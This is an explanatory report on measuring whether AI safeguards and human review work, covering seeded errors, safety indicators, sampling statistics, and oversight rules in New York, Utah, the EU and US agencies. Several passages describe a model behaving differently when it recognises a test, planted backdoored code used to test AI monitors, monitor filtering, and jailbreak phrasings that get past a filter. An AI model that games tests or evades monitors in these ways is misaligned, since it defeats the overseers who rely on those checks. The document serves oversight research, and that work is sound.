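Courts in Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which creditors can win when the defendant doesn't respond. The courts' attorneys have about four minutes on average to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that assesses whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on.

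Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 real cases with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They followed some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted students got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

Several conditions differed from those in the less successful experiments. The students had 80 minutes of training on the task, an explicit list of requirements, and up to ten minutes per case. The quotations probably helped too, because a student could check the claimed date of a last payment by reading one highlighted line instead of searching about 55 pages of documents. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has to read the mammogram again, so checking the suggestion takes about as much work as rating the mammogram unaided. Software can pose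 the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

The Los Angeles experiment is better evidence that AI helps reviewers than that reviewers make AI safer. Testing the second claim requires comparing the assisted students with the assistant alone. The students were ahead by one to three percentage points on six of the seven requirements and behind on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues did not find the overall advantage statistically significant. A result from medicine is more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses, but cardiologists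 who worked with the model usually spotted them, and the combination produced fewer errors overall.

### Turning human review into a monitored safeguard

An approver can't use experiments like these to predict how well the reviewers in a particular office will do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on the subject is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. An organisation that relies on human review therefore has to measure how well its own reviewers do.

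The easiest way to measure human review is to log how often reviewers overrule the system, but interpreting the log requires an audit. Suppose a program decides benefit claims and a reviewer checks each decision before it goes out. The log shows that she overrules 2% of them. Auditors re-examine a random sample of the program's original decisions and find that 6% were wrong. Out of 1,000 decisions, about 60 were wrong and she overruled 20. Even if all 20 were wrong, she missed 40 errors, or two thirds. If only half of the 20 were wrong, she caught ten errors, missed 50, and replaced ten correct decisions with wrong ones. The office then sends out 60 wrong decisions, the same number as it would have without her review.

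In general, the override rate divided by the error rate gives the largest share of errors the reviewer could have caught, but not the smallest. A reviewer who overruled 6% of these decisions might have caught every error or none. Without the audit, a 2% override rate could mean either that the reviewer was careless or that the program made few errors. Override rates also make bad targets, because a reviewer can meet a quota by overruling decisions at random. Some official guidance does treat very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping.

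The Los Angeles court is a real example, although its reviewers were checking creditors' requests, not the output of an AI system. Worledge and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had granted all 92, so its reviewers had missed all six, which is less surprising given that they had four minutes for each case.

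Seeded errors are mistakes that a tester plants on purpose to measure what share of them reviewers catch. Airport screeners in the United States see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process test samples with undisclosed contents alongside those of real patients. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose the same for AI companies. A company would plant flaws in the work of its AI agents, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that got past both its automated monitors and its staff. They know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag, although their employer, Apollo Research, has used planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

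The planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them before they do harm. Reviewers who suspect a test may also look harder than usual, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. It also matters where the tester plants the errors because, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out about AI in public services, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them after further automated filtering, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If the filter discards a transcript that needed review, the staff can't catch the problem, however skilled they are. A test that gives planted errors directly to the reviewers would not detect such filtering failures.

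A third method compares outcomes with and without review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether and how a human reviewed each AI output, what defects were found later, how serious they were, and how long they took to find. Organisations tend to send the riskiest outputs to review, so the reviewed outputs could contain more defects than the rest even if the reviewers were excellent. Choosing at random which outputs to review solves this problem. The benefits office could skip review for a random tenth of small claims and have auditors later check both the reviewed and unreviewed claims. Where an error could kill someone, skipping review is hard to justify, and seeded errors are the better method.

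Human review is a monitored safeguard only if someone must act when the catch rate falls below what the approval assumed. That person might give reviewers fewer cases, show them better evidence, or withdraw the system. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* supported its call with an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds. Article 14 of the Act does not set a minimum catch rate or tell providers how to measure one.

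## How is a safeguard's failure measured, and how much data does it take?

A provider that wanted to promise a minimum catch rate for its reviewers would have to decide what to count, how many cases to check, and how bad the result must be before it acts. The same decisions arise for any other safeguard.

For example, a chatbot might answer patients' questions about their medicines, with a filter that compares each dose with a database and blocks answers that don't match. The chatbot's approval depends on the assumption that at most one in 1,000 of the answers that reach patients contains a wrong dose. That assumption could be false because the database is out of date or the filter misreads "half a tablet twice a day", and nobody will know unless someone checks.

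### From a premise to an alarm

Self-driving car engineers have a well-developed method for checking such premises. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a given use in a given environment. They must also attach safety performance indicators to the claims in that argument. Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, and his colleague Aaron Kane defined these indicators more strictly in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Under their definition, an indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. The metric must come from measurement, not theory, and if it crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses is not yet an indicator in this sense,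 because a 1% miss rate may be fine or terrible depending on what the car's other sensors catch.

For the chatbot, the company could set up the following:

- Claim: at most one in 1,000 answers that reach patients contains a wrong dose.
- Metric: the number of wrong doses that pharmacists find in 3,000 answers drawn at random each month.
- Threshold: seven or more.
- Action: the chatbot stops giving doses and refers patients to a pharmacist until the company has found the cause.

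UL 4600 expects a response as well as a measurement. For cars, the response can range from lowering the speed to grounding the fleet, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They also point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. For example, the chatbot might get the dose of one rarely used heart drug wrong every time, but that drug might not appear in the sample. They therefore propose a second set of indicators to check the first. If a patient is poisoned and no alarm went off beforehand, the company learns that it was measuring the wrong things.

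A poisoning is a lagging indicator because it reveals the problem after the harm. A leading indicator gives earlier warning. For example, if the filter normally holds back 2% of answers and the share suddenly drops to 0.5%, either the chatbot has improved or the filter has stopped working, and the company should find out which. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) goes further and uses measurements to revise the risk assessment itself. If the pharmacists found wrong doses at five times the claimed rate, the company would recalculate the residual risk from the measured rate, and whoever approved the chatbot could reconsider the decision.

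Long-range planners have a related tool, the signpost. *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND report for the US Army (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), defines it as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". In one example, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, but they could collapse if relations between the Soviet Union and the West improved and Europe bought more Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore watched for signs of a thaw and listed the politicians who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

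A signpost can warn the chatbot's maker before any patient gets a wrong dose. One signpost might be a change in the medicines regulator's recommended dose of a common drug. Another might be the share of questions in a language that the testers left out rising above 5%. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and they want planners to decide who will watch them, possibly a different organisation. A count of "serious complaints" would be a poor signpost if the company's own staff decided which complaints were serious.

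Nobody can monitor every assumption, so Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, concentrates on those that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable. The premise about wrong doses is load-bearing because the approval would not be justified without it. According to RAND's summary of the book, unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making, which is a good reason to write assumptions down at approval.

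### How many checks are enough?

If the pharmacists check n random answers and find no wrong doses, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. It works because the chance of finding no errors at a true error rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, compared with about 300 for one in 100.

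Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 300 of the 3,000 answers were in Spanish, finding no failures among them supports a rate of at most one in 100 for Spanish speakers, ten times the claimed rate. The company could check more answers in Spanish or admit that it knows less about them.

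*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before interpreting a count of zero. If the pharmacists recognise only 80% of wrong doses, 3,000 clean checks support a limit of 1.25 in 1,000, slightly weaker than 1 in 1,000. Marking correct answers as wrong does more damage, since a pharmacist who does this once in 1,000 correct answers would double the count for a filter that exactly meets the claim. The company can fix this by having a second pharmacist review every apparent error, which takes little work because there will only be a handful.

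A clean result is also a very strict test. At exactly one error in 1,000, the pharmacists should expect three in 3,000 answers, and would find none only 5% of the time. For monthly monitoring, the company needs an alarm that tolerates a few. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular count of rare, independent events when the expected number is known. For 3,000 checks, it gives these chances that an alarm will sound:

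| Wrong doses needed for an alarm | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 2 in 1,000 | True rate 5 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 71% | 99.9% |
| 7 or more | 3% | 39% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 8% | 93% |

An alarm at seven wrong doses works well for detecting a large failure. At an error rate of five in 1,000, the pharmacists would expect 15 wrong doses and would almost certainly find at least seven. But the alarm would miss a doubling of the error rate in most months. With 12,000 checks a month and an alarm at 19, the company would catch a doubling 87% of the time and have a false alarm 4% of the time. If each check takes two minutes, this would take 400 hours of pharmacists' time a month instead of 100. Whether the extra 300 hours are worthwhile depends on how much harm one more wrong dose in every 1,000 answers would do, which is a medical question rather than a statistical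 one.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but software errors often aren't. If one wrong database entry affects every question about children's ibuprofen, the errors will cluster, and eight in one month may all come from that entry. The count will therefore vary more from month to month than you would expect from the table.

### Looking more than once

The company runs the test every month, with a 3% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, a filter that exactly meets the claim therefore has a 34% chance of setting off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9665¹²). After a couple of those, staff may start to ignore the alarm. Repeated checks can also make a safeguard look better than it is. A company that checks 500 answers at a time and stops as soon as the running total looks good will usually get a good total eventually, much as a manufacturer that retrains a medical program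 often enough will get a version past its test by luck.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for this by setting the stopping rules in advance. Suppose the company wants to know whether the rate of wrong doses is one in 1,000 or five in 1,000. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each wrong dose multiplies the score by five, because an error is five times as likely at the higher rate. Each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.996, because correct answers are slightly less likely at the higher rate. If the score reaches 99, the company concludes that the filter is failing, and if it drops to 1/99, the company accepts the claim. The chance of a wrong conclusion is then about 1% whichever rate is true, however often the company checks the score.

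The method also requires fewer checks on average. Three wrong doses among the first 50 answers are enough to trigger the alarm, and a run with no wrong doses ends after about 1,150 checks. On average, the test takes about 1,900 checks if the true error rate is one in 1,000 and about 1,300 if it is five in 1,000. The fixed monthly sample takes 3,000 checks and gives the wrong result more often.

A filter can break after it passes its test, so monitoring has to continue. In one variant, the cumulative sum chart, the score never falls below its starting value, so months of good results can't offset a sudden decline and hide it. The chart will eventually produce a false alarm, and the company sets the alarm level according to how often it can tolerate one.

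### Why reports alone are slow

The company could wait for complaints instead of using the pharmacists' time. Suppose the chatbot gives 200,000 answers a month and exactly meets the claim, so 200 patients a month get a wrong dose. Perhaps 10% of those errors are noticeable, because the patient feels ill or the dose differs from the label. If patients report 5% of the errors they notice, the company receives one report a month.

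Suppose the filter then gets worse and the number of wrong doses doubles to 400 a month. The company now receives two reports a month on average instead of one, but two reports in a month would have been unremarkable at the old rate. Even if the company knew the old rate exactly, an alarm after six months with a false alarm rate of 4% would catch the doubling only about 65% of the time. If it could compare only with the previous year's 12 reports, it would have only a somewhat better than even chance of recognising the change after a full year. By then 2,400 extra patients would have had a wrong dose. A year of reports at the old rate provides about as much information as 12,000 random checks, which the pharmacists could finish in a month.

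The assumed reporting rate of 5% is not unusually pessimistic. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported was 94%. Severe reactions aren't reliably reported more often. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, only 4% of which had been reported to the national monitoring programme. In an Australian hospital, by contrast, 71.6% of severe skin reactions had been reported.

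Multiplying the company's reports by 25 would give a decent estimate only if the share reported were always 4%, and the shares differ too much for that. A newspaper story about the chatbot might double the number of reports by raising the reporting rate, while the filter works as before. If patients got used to wrong answers and stopped complaining, the number could fall while the filter got worse.

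Reports also lack a denominator, the number of uses in which a failure could have happened. South Wales Police lacked one too, because it didn't know how many people had walked past its cameras. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious drug reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Prescriptions are a rough denominator, and they grew too slowly to explain the whole rise, but they don't show whether the drugs were doing more harm or doctors were reporting more of it. The regulatory guidance described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

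Even a large number of reports can't show how often a failure happens, but reports still have a use that random checks lack. One detailed account of a patient who took ten times the right dose can prove that a failure happened and reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to sample for. Such a report costs the company almost nothing.

### Harms too rare to count

When the harm is rare enough, even a complete count takes too long. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

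That is the best case, because a car with any deaths on its record needs more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. That calculation allows a 5% chance of declaring the cars safer when they aren't, and a 20% chance of missing the improvement. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

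More frequent harms are far easier to measure. For reported injuries, which occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance is only 3.9 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to about three crashes instead of 58. That difference is much too large to be chance. But Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed for the easiest of Kalra and Paddock's tests.

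Most of Waymo's published figures combine data from all the software versions its cars have used without a human driver. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Pooling the data is statistically sound, and researchers have long done the same with other car safety features. But the school bus fault came in with one software release, and a fault like that can persist for months without noticeably changing an average over hundreds of millions of miles. UL 4600 requires companies to record which version each measurement belongs to. A company that does so can at least look for sudden changes after an update, even when it can't calculate a precise rate for each version.

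Some engineers object that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything except the miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without many precautions, and that road miles should add to the confidence those precautions justify. This approach is more realistic and can greatly reduce the miles needed, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. The final confidence also depends heavily on the confidence before the first mile, which can be misplaced, as Boeing's confidence in its assumption about pilots was.

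Language models are safer to test than cars because a developer can run them millions of times without endangering anyone. The developer needs to run many tests because a failure with a probability of one in a billion would still happen about once a day in a service that gives a billion answers a day. Under the rule of three, the developer would need three billion answers without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

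In 2026, several teams published ways to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for failures as rare as one in a billion, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. If an answer must pass through nine stages to become dangerous, and one in ten gets through each, the overall probability is one in a billion. A few thousand samples per stage can still give a usable estimate, because at each stage the researchers continue only from the answers that got through the previous stage.

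Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift sampling towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal activity, and use weights to correct for the uneven sampling. On safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and more reliable than plain random sampling. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow similar methods from physics and chemistry, where researchers have long simulated events that almost never happen. They also study what the rare outputs look like, which an engineer needs to know to prevent them.

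Such methods are needed partly because of safety training. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that this training can suppress unsafe behaviour without eliminating it, leaving failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. The paper estimates the probability of failure for a fixed input. A company that wants the overall failure rate must also know how often users send that input, which it can learn only from real use.

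### When the checks differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the checked cases resemble the ones that matter. Waymo's miles come from the places it chose to serve, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts have cautioned that its cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Those miles are good evidence about such roads but weak evidence about a snowy mountain pass. The chatbot's maker would make a similar mistake if, to protect privacy, it sampled only from patients who had agreed to let pharmacists read their conversations. It would learn little about the patients who had refused, and they might be asking about different drugs.

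Random checks of real use are impractical for measuring some safeguards. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a general chatbot is an attempt to learn how to make a poison, and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those. Only one request in ten million is a missed attempt, and a reviewer could read random conversations for years without finding one. The company has to plant dangerous requests, just as human reviewers are tested with seeded errors. It can measure the miss rate with 3,000 of these, but only for the phrasings its testers thought of.

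People who want the poison will look for other phrasings. Suppose the filter misses one attempt in 1,000 in March, and in April someone posts a phrasing online that works every time. If 1% of attempts use it, the miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the March result, though correct when measured, is out of date within a day. The average miss rate matters much less to an adversary than whether any reliable trick exists, so the company also needs testers who search for one and a way to learn quickly when others have found it.

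A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic has acknowledged. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to five in 1,000 requests in ordinary use, but recognises 90% of the planted requests and answers those perfectly. The testers will measure 0.5 in 1,000 and conclude that the model easily meets a limit of one in 1,000. Planting ten times as many requests would make them more confident of the wrong number. The medicine chatbot's maker can avoid this problem because its pharmacists sample answers that real patients have already received.

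## Does required routine data collection reveal failures?

The maker of the medicine chatbot could sample its answers every month, find five times as many wrong doses as it had claimed, and tell nobody. Some laws and agreements therefore require routine data collection. Two of these requirements, for hiring tools in New York City and prescription renewals in Utah, have been in effect long enough to produce results. The EU's AI Act and US federal policy contain broader requirements, which have produced much less evidence so far.

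### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it that July.

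The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group the tool selects at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio also doesn't show how often recruiters correct the tool's choices.

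In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these postings as if they were applying for jobs. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When a report is missing, an outsider can't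 tell whether the employer broke the law or had nothing to report, a problem the researchers call "null compliance." The sample also consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold bad results, because the maximum fine for not posting is $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 40 get a bad result, and 35 of those 40 don't post it. The public then sees 65 reports, of which only 8% are bad.

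The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. City staff had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were violations, but the evidence was on public websites and the department responsible for enforcement had missed nearly all of it. Its staff had not used their own formal procedure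 or consulted the city's technology office.

The department mostly waited for complaints. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most callers can't get through. All 32 companies in the review had posted an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had posted nothing.

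The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

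### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's arrangement is more specific because the state negotiated it with a single company. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there, which would normally require a licensed clinician. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. A patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their current medicine, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not prescribe controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

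Physicians check the AI's decisions in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Each month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of these decisions physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. It must also report complaints and excerpts from a random sample of cases. These reports directly test the premise that the AI decides as a physician would.

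The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) found out about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, warning that patients who keep refilling a prescription without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied the next day that a licensed physician was reviewing and approving every renewal in the first phase. That was a strong safeguard, but under the agreement it lasts only for the first 250 patients.

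In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious, and that the state considered this appropriate for a new system.

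The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the second physician saw only the disputed cases. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it, even though a second physician might have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a fairer comparison, in which reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small.

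The physicians also based their judgments on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI fails to ask a patient about fainting, a physician who reads its notes may approve the renewal too, and the report will count this as agreement. Access to the patient's health records would help expose such gaps. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office considered requiring this access, and the slides list better health record requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

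Harm to patients is harder to detect than disagreement between reviewers. Doctronic must report a bad health outcome from a renewal only if it "becomes aware" of it, but a patient whose blood pressure medicine has stopped working may never connect a later stroke with the renewal. The agreement provides for a yearly review of clinical outcomes only in the third phase, when physicians no longer check most renewals.

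The agreement lists the rates that Doctronic will measure but sets no thresholds for them. A later agreement with another company, Legion, does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time for the first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91%, or even its 97%, would have fallen short if the state counted agreement in the same way. The state may not, because a physician who asks for a laboratory result hasn't necessarily found the renewal unsafe. Meeting a threshold would also leave some doubt, because four disagreements in 250 requests would meet the first one but be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

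So far, the routine reports have revealed caution and mild disagreement but no serious failure. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its public status page, that it had received two monthly reports. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. More worryingly, outside testers who deliberately attacked the system identified potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. Monthly figures on ordinary patients would probably not show such weaknesses.

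The office and Doctronic also agreed to collect core safety data first and leave other measures, including the effects on particular groups of patients, for later. That order is sensible for a small pilot, although it gives the company some say in what the state learns about it. The state has since removed one drug from the approved list but did not give the reason in its slides. It has also arranged for outsiders to validate Doctronic's data. The American College of Physicians wants independently validated evidence before the AI renews prescriptions on its own.

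The third phase will provide much less information per renewal. If Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 5% of them, they will check 100. If they find no bad renewals among those 100, the rule of three puts the overall rate below about 3%, which could still mean 60 bad renewals a month. A full year of clean samples would lower that limit to five a month, provided the software didn't change during the year.

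Utah's officials will also have many more reports to read. In October the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The slides included a request for the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

### Monitoring plans under the EU's AI Act

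Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data while a system is in use, and to judge from it whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Each provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. For a program that ranks job applicants, a good plan might have customers report the rankings by sex each quarter, along with how many rankings recruiters overruled and an audit of a random sample.

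However, Article 72 doesn't require those particular measurements. It requires monitoring in proportion to the risk and leaves the details to the plan. It also doesn't require providers to send their results to a regulator at set times. Providers must report serious incidents separately, but other data normally stay inside the company unless an authority asks for them.

The Act originally required the European Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. This would give providers flexibility, which is useful because a plan for a system that marks exams has little in common with one for a system used in border control. But if each provider defines an error in its own way, an authority can't easily tell which of two hiring programs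 is worse.

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. As The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 72 has little practical effect, because providers have no binding requirements to monitor against. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that providers need. It also lets companies sell hiring software for at least 16 more months without collecting the data Article 72 requires, and the Act largely exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

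### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI for declining performance and harmful effects. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as decisions about who receives a disability benefit. Agencies must also test the AI before use, assess its impact, train the staff who oversee it, and give people a way to appeal.

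Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a system, but must give written reasons and publish a summary. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The public can learn from an inventory that a benefits program exists and that someone monitors it, but the memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish the program's error rate. Agencies also largely decide which of their systems are high-impact, much as New York employers decide whether Local Law 144 applies to them.

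Earlier inventories were unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had supplied some incomplete or inaccurate data. Those inventories predate M-25-21, so they provide little evidence about compliance with its monitoring rules, but they show the weakness of relying on agencies to list their own systems. City & State (2026) reported that state auditors raised a similar concern about New York City's government that year. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more completely or that they are using more AI.

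### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The best survey of the obstacles to monitoring comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They grouped participants' comments and passages from the papers by theme. This shows which obstacles specialists mention, but not how common each one is or how much it costs to overcome.

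Participants repeatedly raised the cost of monitoring, which takes computing power and staff who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sometimes there is no right answer to compare with. A physician in Utah can judge a renewal on the spot, but when a hiring program rejects an applicant, nobody finds out how well that person would have done the job. Participants also warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. Utah's early reports fit this pattern because they concentrate on agreement between physicians and the AI and leave most health outcomes for later.

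Sampling largely answers the objection about cost. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on the number of checks, not the number of uses, so 3,000 random checks are about as informative for a service that gives 30 million answers a month as for one that gives 300,000. A large company therefore pays very little per user. A start-up that handles only 3,000 cases a month would have to check every one to get the same evidence. New York lets employers that use the same software pool their data, which spreads the cost but can hide a problem at one employer. A regulator could instead accept weaker evidence from a small company at first and require stronger evidence as its business grows.

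The privacy objection is that someone has to read what people told the system. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom and compare the extreme form of such scanning to the EU proposal to scan private messages. Even without names, the time and details of an exchange can identify the person.

Companies can reduce the intrusion by having a few reviewers read a small random sample and report only the totals. Stein and Dunlop note that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes statistics from it. They also describe software that lets researchers analyse records without seeing them. But aggregating data makes it harder to learn what causes failures. A monthly count can show that the medicine chatbot gives too many wrong doses, but someone has to read the answers to discover that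 it misinterprets "half a tablet".

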